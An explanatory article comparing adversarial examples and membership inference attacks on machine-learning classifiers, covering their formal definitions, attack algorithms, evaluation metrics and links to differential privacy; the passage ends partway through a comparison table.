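# Adversarial examples and membership inference: do both attacks exploit out-of-distribution inputs?

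## The claim that the two attacks have a common cause

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model's prediction wrong. Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Security researchers have mostly studied the first attack and privacy researchers the second; Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) wrote in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that the two domains had "typically been considered separately". Yet both attacks are usually explained by a model that reacts too strongly to small differences, and by inputs that the training data did not cover. If the attacks do share these causes, one theory could explain both, and perhaps one defence could stop them.

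### Classifiers and the data they learn from

The debate is mostly about classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the fields of a medical record, and returns a label from a fixed list. The function from inputs to labels is its decision rule. This rule divides the space of possible inputs into regions with different labels, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted label changes.

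A neural network's last step, the softmax function, turns raw scores into one probability per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest probability. The model's confidence in a label is the probability it assigns to that label. Membership inference usually relies on confidence in the true label, and Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use "confidence" in that sense in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*.

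Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single record is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true label. If that probability, the model's confidence in the true label, is 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. At 0.6 it is 0.51, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The loss reaches zero only at complete confidence, so training can keep lowering it by raising the model's confidence on its training records long after the model labels them correctly.

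Learning theory assumes that records come from a training distribution, which gives a probability to every possible pair of input and label. For a hospital, this distribution would cover every patient who might come in, weighted by how likely each is to come. Nobody observes the whole distribution. The hospital has only a training sample, a finite number of records drawn at random from it. A designer wants low average loss over the whole distribution, but the training algorithm can only work on the average over the sample. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and its performance on fresh data from the same distribution. The fresh data need not be unusual, only records that the model did not train on. A model with a large gap overfits. One image classifier that Song and colleagues examined labelled 100% of its training images correctly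 and 95% of its test images, a gap of five percentage points.

### A road sign and a patient record

Suppose an attacker changes a road sign slightly, so that a person still reads it easily but a car's classifier returns a different label. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks on machine learning, gives the example of a car that accelerates because its vision system has misread a sign. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can find such a change by computing, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and then moving every pixel a small step in that direction. On a standard set of handwritten digits, *SoK* reports, a model with close to the best accuracy of its day misclassified 89.4% of the images made this way. These attacks can also work on physical objects. *SoK* describes printed adversarial images that still fooled a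 classifier when photographed, and patterned spectacle frames that made a face-recognition model misidentify the wearer.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and lets outsiders query it. An attacker who already has one person's record submits it and uses the output to judge whether it was in the training set. As Song and colleagues point out, learning that it was would reveal that the person had been a patient there. If the hospital built the training set from people with a particular disease, it would also reveal the diagnosis. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) gives the usual explanation for why this attack works, which is that neural networks tend to memorize training data and so show lower loss and higher confidence on members, the records in the training set. The difference may be slight for any one record, but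 it becomes statistically significant over many records.

The roadside attacker wants the model to make a wrong prediction. The hospital attacker wants to learn whether a record was in the training data, leaves the record unchanged, and does not care whether the model's answer is medically right. *Who's Afraid of Thomas Bayes?* (2021) says the attacks target "wildly different parts of the process", with membership inference targeting the confidentiality of training data and adversarial examples the integrity of predictions. The US standards institute NIST also separates them. Its taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, has one class for evasion, the security term for attacks with adversarial examples, and another for privacy attacks. None of this rules out a common cause, because attacks with different aims can exploit the same weakness.

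### The argument, and who holds which part

The case for a common cause runs as follows.

1. Learning algorithms assume that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data.
2. Both attackers query the model at inputs where that assumption does not constrain its behaviour.
3. At such inputs the decision rule is over-sensitive. The maker of adversarial examples exploits the sensitivity, and the membership attacker reads it.
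4. So one framework of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that are unlikely under the training distribution, covers both attacks.

This is a composite. Its parts come from different authors, who did not all intend them for this use.

The assumption of identical distributions is the least controversial part. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), Biggio, Corona and colleagues call it stationarity and observe that adversaries break it on purpose. A spammer who learns that a filter reacts to the word "cheap" writes "che4p" instead, and the filter then receives mail unlike the mail it was trained on. Papernot and colleagues go further, taking the view that most attacks arise because an adversary changes the distribution, during training or in use, so that the training and deployment data no longer match. These attacks include poisoning,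 in which the attacker tampers with the training data, as well as adversarial examples.

They use learning theory to explain why a mismatch does so much damage. The standard guarantee concerns expected loss, which is an average over the distribution, so errors on improbable inputs barely affect it. If some kind of road scene makes up one input in a million, a model can misclassify every such scene and lose only 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy. An attacker who can produce such scenes will then cause an error every time. Even a model with 100% accuracy can be wrong throughout a region that has zero probability under the distribution.

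Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, accepts that the assumption works well for tasks such as machine translation or the game of Go, but shows how it shapes the design of a classifier. A medical insurer's model might sort people into three groups: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. Its softmax assigns the three groups probabilities that must add up to one, and training with cross-entropy loss treats every label as certain. If the model receives the record of a patient whose only complaint is nearsightedness, it must still choose one of the three groups. No step checks whether the input belongs in any of them. Papernot adds that the error would remain even if the model had learned the underlying distribution perfectly.

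For adversarial examples, there is a good argument for the premise about where attackers query, although a sign with a few altered pixels may be much closer to its classifier's training data than the nearsighted patient is to the insurer's. For membership inference, the premise has little support. In explaining how the assumption fails, Papernot does mention adversaries who inspect healthcare models to recover sensitive data. But the privacy attack on the accompanying list is model inversion, in which the attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct a typical input of some class, and the list doesn't include membership inference. The 2016 survey does discuss membership inference, but there Papernot and colleagues attribute it to differences between the model's responses to points that were in its training data and points that were not. They accordingly propose different remedies for the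 two kinds of attack. They want models that withstand distribution shifts to counter attacks on integrity, and differential privacy to protect training data. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output of the training algorithm by at most a fixed factor.

The evidence for the premise about over-sensitivity is mixed. In the 2018 version of *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for surveys in computer security), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues conclude that privacy depends on how sensitive a learning algorithm is to its training data, and security on how sensitive the finished model is to its inputs. They call these notions related but warn in a footnote that they are not identical. More recent work connects the two through model explanations, which are outputs that indicate which features of an input drove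 a prediction. *DeepLeak* (2026) traces the leakage of membership through explanations to several factors, including sensitivity to input perturbations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, lists geometry near the decision boundary and differences in robustness among the signals that separate members from non-members. These findings partly support the premise, since they show that a model's reaction to small input changes can carry information about its training set. They leave open whether the inputs concerned were out-of-distribution, as the argument requires.

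Biggio and colleagues built a single framework for evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, which describes attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. For privacy attacks, they make no assumption about the origin of the data, which need not be samples from any distribution. The framework can therefore cover both attacks even if they have different causes. Song and colleagues studied the two attacks together and found that defences against adversarial examples can make membership inference easier. They attribute this to the defences increasing the influence of individual training records on the model, an explanation that does not involve unusual inputs.

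### Outside the distribution, or only outside the sample

The premise most in doubt is that both attacks query out-of-distribution inputs, and the doubt concerns membership inference. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) treats that attack as a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh record from the distribution that supplied the training set. Because both come from the same distribution, any particular record is equally likely to arrive either way, and members are no more or less typical of the distribution than fresh records. An attacker who knows the distribution perfectly but cannot query the model therefore does no better than chance, so any advantage must come from the model.

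Membership inference can succeed even when all the inputs come from one distribution, as learning theory assumes. As an extreme case, suppose a classifier with ten equally common labels keeps its training records in a lookup table. It returns the stored label for any record in the table and guesses at random for everything else, so it is correct for every member and for about one non-member in ten. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the prediction is correct will identify every member and misjudge only a tenth of the non-members. The attack exploits the generalization gap, which is the difference between the classifier's accuracy on training records and on fresh ones.

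Fresh records are outside the training sample, and training directly constrains a model only at the points in its sample. This is probably what makes the common-cause argument attractive. But nearly every input that a useful model receives is outside its training sample, including the ordinary ones it handles well, whereas out-of-distribution inputs are supposed to be unusual. If "out-of-distribution" means outside the distribution for the road sign but outside the sample for the patient record, the term describes two different causes.

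A model can also give a wrong answer without leaking membership. Papernot's nearsighted patient gets a wrong answer even from a model that has recovered the distribution perfectly. Such a model would be the same whichever sample it had learned from, so its outputs could reveal nothing about who was in the sample. The guessing game does not rule out a weaker version of the premise, in which the members that leak most are rare records from parts of the distribution where the sample is thin. Only experiments can settle whether those members are the most exposed.

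Whether the two attacks have a common cause affects the choice of defence. Papernot proposes that a system check whether its training data support a prediction before releasing it, and reject inputs that lack support. The system could, for instance, compare the input with the training records whose internal representations are closest. If both attacks relied on out-of-distribution inputs, this check would help against both. But the nearest training record to a member is the member itself, so the check will usually let it through. To catch membership inference, Papernot suggests nearly the reverse, which is to log queries that match training points or fall very close to them, and look for a burst of such queries in a short time. Papernot also proposes withholding low-confidence predictions, but this would not hide the high confidence that reveals members.

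Differential privacy addresses membership inference directly because it limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. It does not guarantee that a road-sign classifier will still be correct when someone alters a few pixels. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made from its own training data, can make the model more robust but less private, if Song and colleagues are right that it ties the model more closely to its training records. A hospital that used adversarial training to protect its patients' privacy, believing that both attacks have one cause, could make it easier to infer whose records were in the training data.

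## How each attack is formulated

The road-sign attacker searches the slightly altered versions of one image for one that the classifier gets wrong. The hospital attacker cannot search in this way because the patient's record is fixed. Instead, the attacker looks at the model's output for the record and judges whether a model trained on that record would be more likely to produce that output than a model that was not.

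### Adversarial examples as a search

Take a classifier that has finished training, an input x and its true label y. The attacker may add a change δ to the input, provided that the size of the change, ‖δ‖, does not exceed a budget ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the attack as a maximization of the loss L:

maximize L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

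An altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if the model gives it a label other than the correct one, y. Song and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which require a particular one.

Attackers maximize the loss because most small changes to the input leave the predicted label the same. The loss rises or falls a little with every change, so attackers can use it to choose a direction. A high loss does not guarantee a wrong label, though. If there are ten labels and the model's confidence in the true one drops to 0.3, the true label may still be the most probable. The model is certain to be wrong only once that confidence is below 0.1.

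The definition assumes that y is still the correct label after the change, so the budget has to be small enough to make this true. Mądry and colleagues choose the allowed changes to reflect what looks similar to a person and leave more comprehensive measures of similarity to future research. Two measures are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value, and the ℓ2, or Euclidean, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) adds ℓ0, which counts how many values change.

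The choice of distance measure matters in practice because a model that withstands every change within a budget set with one measure may fail within a budget set with another. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones, uses the customary budgets for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. These budgets are 8/255 in maximum-coordinate distance or 0.5 in Euclidean distance. The first lets every colour value move by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each photograph has 3,072 such values, and moving all of them by 8 produces a Euclidean change of about 1.7, more than three times the Euclidean budget.

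This definition does not refer to the training distribution. An altered sign is an adversarial example if it is close enough to the original and the model mislabels it, however common or rare such signs are.

An older formulation fixes the outcome and minimizes the change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and looked for the image closest to x that the classifier f would give a chosen label l:

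minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value between 0 and 1

They could not solve this exactly for neural networks, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label l, adjusting the weight until the result had that label. For every image and network they tested, they found a misclassified version that was hard to tell from the original by eye. They also compared the results with random noise. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Changes of about 0.06, chosen by the search, reduced its accuracy to zero, so the direction of a change can evidently matter far more than its size.

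*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) drops the target label and defines a classifier's robustness at x as the length of the smallest change that alters the predicted label, which is the distance from x to the decision boundary. If the model labels x correctly, an adversarial example exists within budget ε only when this distance is at most ε. The distance can therefore be used to check any budget, whereas the maximization has to be solved separately for each one. If the model already mislabels x, the distance can't be interpreted this way, because crossing the boundary may correct the error.

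Finding the exact distance is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). This means that no known algorithm finds it efficiently in general, and practical attacks sometimes overestimate it drastically. DeepFool approximates the distance by treating the classifier as linear around the current point, moving to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeating until the label changes. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, its changes were on average about a fifth as large as those from a cruder, single-step attack, so measuring with the cruder attack would have made the same networks seem about five times as robust.

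### Projected gradient descent

The usual algorithm for the maximization is projected gradient descent. Despite its name it climbs, because descending on the negative of the loss is the same as ascending on the loss. Song and colleagues write one step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + η · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))]

where η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π stands for the projection back into the budget. The algorithm runs as follows.

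1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point. It contains one number per input value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. The model's parameters stay as they are.
3. Keep only the sign of each number, and move every input value by η in the direction of its sign.
4. If the new point lies outside the budget, replace it with the nearest point inside. For maximum-coordinate distance, this means cutting back any value that has moved more than ε from its original.
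5. Repeat from the second step, either a fixed number of times or until the loss stops rising.

Using only the sign of the gradient suits maximum-coordinate distance because the budget applies to each value separately, so an attacker gains nothing by changing an unimportant pixel less than an important one. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε from the original input, changing every pixel once, as in the road-sign example.

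The loss of a neural network has many local maxima around any input, so the algorithm could stop at a poor one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran the algorithm from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but for any one image and network the final losses were close together, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated points with much higher loss.

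For this reason, a failed search may only mean that the attack was weak, whereas a single adversarial example shows that the model is vulnerable at that input. Researchers reduce the risk of relying on a weak attack by combining several. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the popular AutoAttack ensemble, which contains two variants of projected gradient descent, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradients. VanillaBench takes 98 CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard that tests them all with this ensemble at a budget of 8/255.

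The share of test inputs that a model still labels correctly under attack is usually called its robust accuracy. It depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. The best CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained labelled 46% of images correctly against the strongest attackers, who had its parameters, and more than 64% against attackers who built their images without access to the model.

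### A model with two inputs

A small invented model illustrates the search. It takes two numbers, a and b, and computes the score s = 2a − b. If the score is above zero, it predicts "positive" with confidence 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The record (1, 0.5), whose true label is positive, has a score of 1.5, so the model classifies it correctly with a confidence of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20.

The decision boundary is the line where 2a = b. For a linear score, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the distance to the boundary in closed form. Both the distance and the nearest boundary point depend on how distance is measured. The Euclidean distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 1.5/√5 or about 0.67, and the nearest point is (0.4, 0.8). The maximum-coordinate distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 1.5/3 = 0.5, and the nearest point is (0.5, 1).

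We now run projected gradient descent with a step size of 0.25, keeping each coordinate within 0.6 of its original value. The gradient of the loss at the starting point is about (−0.36, 0.18), so every step lowers a and raises b.

| Step | Point (a, b) | Score | Confidence in the true label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
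| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3, before projection | (0.25, 1.25) | −0.75 | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| 3, after projection | (0.4, 1.1) | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.85 |

After the third step, each value has moved by 0.75, which exceeds the budget of 0.6, so the projection reduces each change to 0.6. The score is now negative and the prediction is wrong, so (0.4, 1.1) is an adversarial example. Further steps return to the same point. Lowering both values by 0.6 would have used the same budget, but the score would still have been 0.9 and the prediction still right.

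With a budget of 0.4, the attacker reaches the highest loss at (0.6, 0.9), where the score is 0.3 and the model is still correct. Because the score is linear, this is certain to be the worst point, so the record has no adversarial example within 0.4. If the same attack failed on a deep network, an adversarial example within 0.4 could still exist.

### Membership inference as a game

The standard definition of membership inference is a game between a challenger and an attacker, set out in *The Unintended Consequences of Overfitting* (Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha, 2017). The challenger draws n records at random from a distribution, trains a model on them, and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to give the attacker one of those records or a fresh one. The attacker sees the record and its true label, can query the model, and knows n and the distribution. The attacker then guesses whether the record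 was in the training set.

Membership advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, so random guessing, which is right half the time, scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. Yeom and colleagues show that this equals the true positive rate (the share of members that the attacker calls members) minus the false positive rate (the share of non-members that the attacker calls members). An attack that correctly identifies 60% of members but also labels 40% of non-members as members has an advantage of 0.2.

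The probability in this definition is taken over the random draw of the training set, the coin flip, the choice of record and any random choices the attacker makes. Membership advantage therefore measures an attack's average performance across the many possible models that a training method could produce and the many possible records. It may be a poor guide to the risk that one hospital's model poses to one patient.

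Versions of the game differ in whether a fresh record that happens to be in the training set can still count as a non-member. Yeom and colleagues allow this, so the best possible advantage in their version is slightly below 1. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) exclude such records in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. Yeom and colleagues object to the exclusion because it would reward an attacker for knowing which records are common, and so likely to be in any training set, even if the model leaked nothing. The difference is negligible for photographs or detailed medical records, which almost never repeat.

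Other assumptions in the membership inference game matter more. The standard game flips a fair coin to decide whether the record is a member. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) replaces the coin with a probability p of membership, and points out that most attacks assume p = 0.5 although training sets are often a small part of the population. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) objects that the game concerns one record while the experiments judge many at once, and redefines the game to cover many records.

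### From one threshold to a test for each record

In the simplest membership inference attack, the attacker queries the model, computes the loss on the record's true label, and calls the record a member if the loss is below a threshold. With cross-entropy, this is the same as checking whether the model's confidence in the true label is above a threshold. Yeom and colleagues analyse a variant for losses bounded by B, in which the attacker answers "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by B. The advantage of this attack is the generalization gap divided by B.

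For models that predict a quantity rather than a label, the attacker is assumed to know how the model's errors are distributed on training records and on new ones. The attacker then assigns each record to whichever group makes its observed error more probable. This already compares two hypotheses, but it uses the same pair of distributions for every record.

An outsider usually does not know how a model behaves on its own training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) addresses this with shadow models, which are imitations of the target model that the attacker trains. The attacker gathers data resembling the target's training data, trains several shadow models on parts of it, and records their outputs on the records they trained on and on an equal number they did not. The attacker knows which records each shadow model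 trained on, so can correctly label every output "in" or "out". The attacker then uses these labelled outputs to train classifiers called attack models, one for each class of the original task. To test whether a record was in the target's training data, the attacker feeds the target's output for it to the attack model for that record's class.

Shokri and colleagues tested this attack on models they had built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, without knowing what kind of model either service used. The training data were 10,000 shoppers' purchase histories, sorted into 100 shopping styles, and the attack used 20 shadow models. Half of the tested records were members. The attack's median precision across classes, meaning the share of records it labeled as members that were members, was 94% for the Google model and 74% for the Amazon model, and it identified nearly every member.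 On a Google model trained on Texas hospital stays, with ten shadow models, precision was above 70% for half of the 100 classes.

Shokri and colleagues describe how attackers who lack data similar to the target's training data can generate some by querying the target. Starting from a random record, the attacker repeatedly changes a few features and keeps the changes that raise the target's confidence in a chosen class. This search over inputs resembles the one for adversarial examples, but it only supplies training data for the shadow models. The synthetic records all receive high confidence, whether or not a shadow model trained on them, so the attack model has to pick up subtler differences than high confidence alone. Shokri and colleagues warn that the search may fail for high-resolution images because there are too many possible inputs to explore.

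A rule that treats all records of a class alike overlooks how much records differ. Almost any competent model will be confident about a clear photograph of a horse, including a model that has never trained on it, while an odd photograph may get a mediocre confidence even from a model that has. The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues therefore makes a separate comparison for each record. It considers all the models that could result from training sets that include the record, and all those that could result from training sets that do not. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says how to choose between two such hypotheses. Of all tests with the same false positive rate, the one with the highest true positive rate computes

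Λ = (probability of the observation if the record was in) / (probability of the observation if it was out)

and answers "member" when Λ is above a threshold.

Ideally, the observation would be the whole trained model, but nobody can compute the probability of that, so Carlini and colleagues use a single number, the target's confidence in the record's true label. They train shadow models on random subsets of the data so that each record is in half of the subsets, 128 out of 256 in most of their experiments. This gives two collections of confidences for each record, one from models trained on it and one from models trained without it. Confidences cluster near 0 and 1, so the attack converts each confidence p into ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9. On this scale each collection is roughly normally distributed. The attack fits a normal distribution to each and computes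 how probable the target's value is under both.

A version that needs less computation trains all its shadow models without the record and measures how unusual the target model's confidence would be for a non-member. Both versions improve if the attacker also queries mirrored and shifted copies of the image, since the target model probably trained on such copies. The two curves are farther apart for some records than for others, and a test with inserted outliers suggests that unusual records are among the most exposed.

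In *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) identify two signals in this ratio. Training on a record usually raises the model's confidence in it, and it also makes that confidence vary less from one training run to the next. Their attack keeps the ratio but compares it with the ratios of randomly chosen records outside the training set. They report that this raises the true positive rate by more than 25% over strong earlier attacks when false positives must be rare.

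### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to show the problem with average accuracy. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users without error and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is useless, while the first is a serious breach of privacy because it completely exposes a few people.

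Real attacks differ in the same way. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, the loss threshold is right about 60% of the time, but this accuracy comes from recognizing non-members. It is always right about the 1% of images with the highest loss, which it classifies as non-members. For the 1% with the lowest loss, which it classifies as members with the most confidence, it is right only 48% of the time. Recognizing non-members doesn't help an attacker who wants to show that a patient's data was used for training.

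For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. They compared attacks on CIFAR-10 models in both ways.

| Attack | Average accuracy | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with an attack model (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% |
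| Likelihood ratio (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The three attacks have similar average accuracy, but by the recommended measure, the likelihood-ratio attack finds 28 times as many members as the shadow-model attack. Part of the improvement comes from using a separate threshold for each record, which alone raises the share of members that the loss-threshold attack finds from 0.0% to 1.7%. Rescaling the confidence, fitting normal distributions and adding queries then raise the share to 8.4%. Without separate thresholds, rescaling and extra queries reach only 0.1%.

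False positives matter so much because non-members usually outnumber members. Suppose that 1,000 of a region's 100,000 inhabitants are in a hospital's training set. The attack on the Google purchase model flagged nearly all members. Of the records it flagged, 94% were members, which implies that it also flagged about 6% of non-members. At those rates, an attack would flag nearly all 1,000 patients and about 6,300 other people, so only about one flagged person in seven would be a patient. At the likelihood-ratio attack's rates, it would flag 84 patients and 99 others, so it would find far fewer patients, but nearly half of the people it flagged would be patients.

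Even so, laboratory results can overstate the attack's success. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues (2026) tested it on models trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting. They let the attacker set thresholds only from shadow models, since a real attacker lacks the target's membership labels, and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members. Under these conditions, the share of flagged records that were members often fell from nearly all to much less. At extremely low false positive rates, the set of flagged records also changed considerably when they repeated the training, although the ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more stable. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a particular person's record was in the training data, even when the attack performs well in laboratory tests.

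A low false positive rate is not the right standard for every use. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) matches the metric to the application. In screening for copyrighted works, for example, missing a member may be the worse mistake, and the priority is then a low false negative rate.

### The same record under a membership attack

The likelihood-ratio attack can also target the two-input model. The model's weights, 2 and −1, came from one training run. A different training set would have produced slightly different weights, and therefore a different score for the record (1, 0.5). With two labels, the score equals the rescaled confidence ln(p/(1 − p)), so the attacker can use it directly.

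Suppose the attacker trains many shadow models. The record's score averages 1.5 across models trained on it and 0.5 across the others, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The attacker then queries the deployed model, which comes from another training run and has the weights 1.9 and −1. That model gives the record a score of 1.4.

A score of 1.4 is 0.2 standard deviations below the average for members and 1.8 above the average for non-members. At that score, the normal curve for members has a height of 0.78, and the curve for non-members has a height of 0.16. Dividing the first height by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 5. If the record had a 50% chance of being a member before the score was known, the probability is now 83%. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the probability is now about 5%.

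Whether the attacker should call the record a member depends on which errors they can tolerate. A threshold of 1.0, halfway between the averages, would classify the record as a member. It would catch 84% of members and wrongly flag 16% of non-members, for a membership advantage of 0.68. To keep false positives at 0.1%, the attacker would have to raise the threshold to about 2.05, which only 14% of members reach. The record would then be classified as a non-member, although the evidence still favours membership by five to one.

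A second record shows why each record needs its own pair of curves. Suppose its score averages 3.0 in models trained on it and 2.8 in models not trained on it, again with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the deployed model gives it 3.0. A single threshold for all records would treat this record as more likely to be a member than the first, because the model is more confident about it. But its likelihood ratio is only 1.08, so the score is almost no evidence of whether it was in the training set.

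### Choosing an input or judging a given one

In the adversarial calculation, the attacker changed the input from (1, 0.5) to (0.4, 1.1) while the model stayed fixed at 2a − b. In the membership calculation, the input stayed at (1, 0.5), and the attacker asked how its score would vary across models trained on different sets. A membership attacker may also query altered copies of a record, but only to gather more evidence about the original.

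The two attackers also face different kinds of difficulty. An attacker who has the parameters of a road-sign classifier has all the information needed to determine whether an adversarial example exists within the budget, but the amount of computation required is an obstacle. The hospital attacker, by contrast, lacks information. If a model could produce the same score whether or not it trained on the record, no amount of computation on that score can show whether it did. An attacker can easily confirm a successful adversarial example by submitting it and seeing the wrong label, but a membership attacker normally has no way to check a verdict.

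| | Adversarial example | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The change to the input, within the budget | The test and its threshold, any shadow models, and any extra queries |
| What stays fixed | The trained model, the original input and its true label | The trained model, the record and its true label |
| What is unknown | Whether the model mislabels some input within the budget, and where that input lies | Whether the record was in the training set |
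| What counts as success | A wrong label for the altered input | A correct verdict on the record, with few false positives over many records |
| Where probability comes in | Not at all for one model and one input; robust accuracy averages over test inputs | The draw of the training set, the randomness of training, the coin and the choice of record; for one record's likelihood ratio, only the training set and the randomness of training |

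## Sensitivity to the input and sensitivity to the training set

Let F(S, x) be the output, such as the confidence in the true label, that a model trained on the set S gives for the input x. An adversarial attacker changes x, and a membership attacker tries to infer whether a particular example is in S. If both attacks come from a decision rule that is "too sensitive", it matters whether the output is too sensitive to x or to S.

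### One function with two arguments

Input sensitivity is how much the output changes when S stays fixed and x moves:

largest |F(S, x + δ) − F(S, x)| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Training-set sensitivity is how much the output changes when x stays fixed and one record z leaves the training set:

|F(S, x) − F(S without z, x)|

In membership inference, z is usually the queried record. Training is partly random, so each of the two outputs is in practice a distribution, as in the likelihood-ratio attack.

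In the two-input model from the previous section, moving the record (1, 0.5) within a budget of 0.6 changed its score by 1.8, and leaving it out of the training set changed its average score by 1.0. If leaving it out had not changed its scores, an attacker could not have used them to infer membership, but the adversarial example at (0.4, 1.1) would still have existed.

Differential privacy limits training-set sensitivity. Formally, a randomized training algorithm A satisfies it if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible trained models,

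P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^κ · P[A(S′) ∈ O] + τ

A smaller privacy budget κ is stricter, and τ is a small allowance for failure. (Papers usually write ε and δ for these, but here those letters already stand for the adversarial attacker's budget and change.) The inequality also applies to membership verdicts, because they depend on the trained model. An attacker's true positive rate is at most e^κ times the false positive rate, plus τ. With κ = 2 and a negligible τ, an attacker who accepts 0.1% false positives can find at most 0.74% of members. The likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4% of members at the same false positive rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 models.

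The inequality holds for any query the attacker makes, because it applies to the whole trained model. It does not limit how much the model's output may vary between inputs.

### When the two conditions become one

Even so, the two conditions have the same mathematical form. Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, express both with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions with densities p and q, the divergence of order λ > 1 is

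D_λ(P, Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · ln ∫ q(y) · (p(y)/q(y))^λ dy

The fraction p(y)/q(y) is a likelihood ratio, like the one in the likelihood-ratio attack. The divergence averages a power of this ratio over outcomes drawn from Q, and a higher order λ gives more weight to outcomes where the ratio is large. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. It becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence as λ approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as λ approaches infinity. Differential privacy with τ = 0 requires this logarithm to be at most κ.

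For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s and averages a distance d apart, the divergence of order λ is λd²/(2s²). The first record in the previous section's membership example had average scores of 1.5 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its divergence of order 2 is 4. The second record, with averages of 3.0 and 2.8, has a divergence of 0.16, which is consistent with how little its score revealed. Both divergences grow without limit as λ increases, so normally distributed noise cannot satisfy the strictest form of differential privacy. Rényi differential privacy instead limits the divergence at a finite order.

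Pinot and colleagues consider any randomized procedure M that maps an input to a distribution over outputs. M is Rényi-private if D_λ(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ κ for all inputs x and x′ within distance α of each other. M is robust if, for x drawn from the data distribution, the probability that some x′ within α of x violates this bound is at most γ. When γ = 0, the two definitions coincide for almost every x. This follows directly from the definitions, and Pinot and colleagues note that the equivalence holds "without instantiating the spaces", meaning without specifying the inputs, outputs or distances.

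Once someone does, M stands for two different procedures.

| | Differential privacy | Robustness to adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure M | The training algorithm | The finished classifier, with some randomness added |
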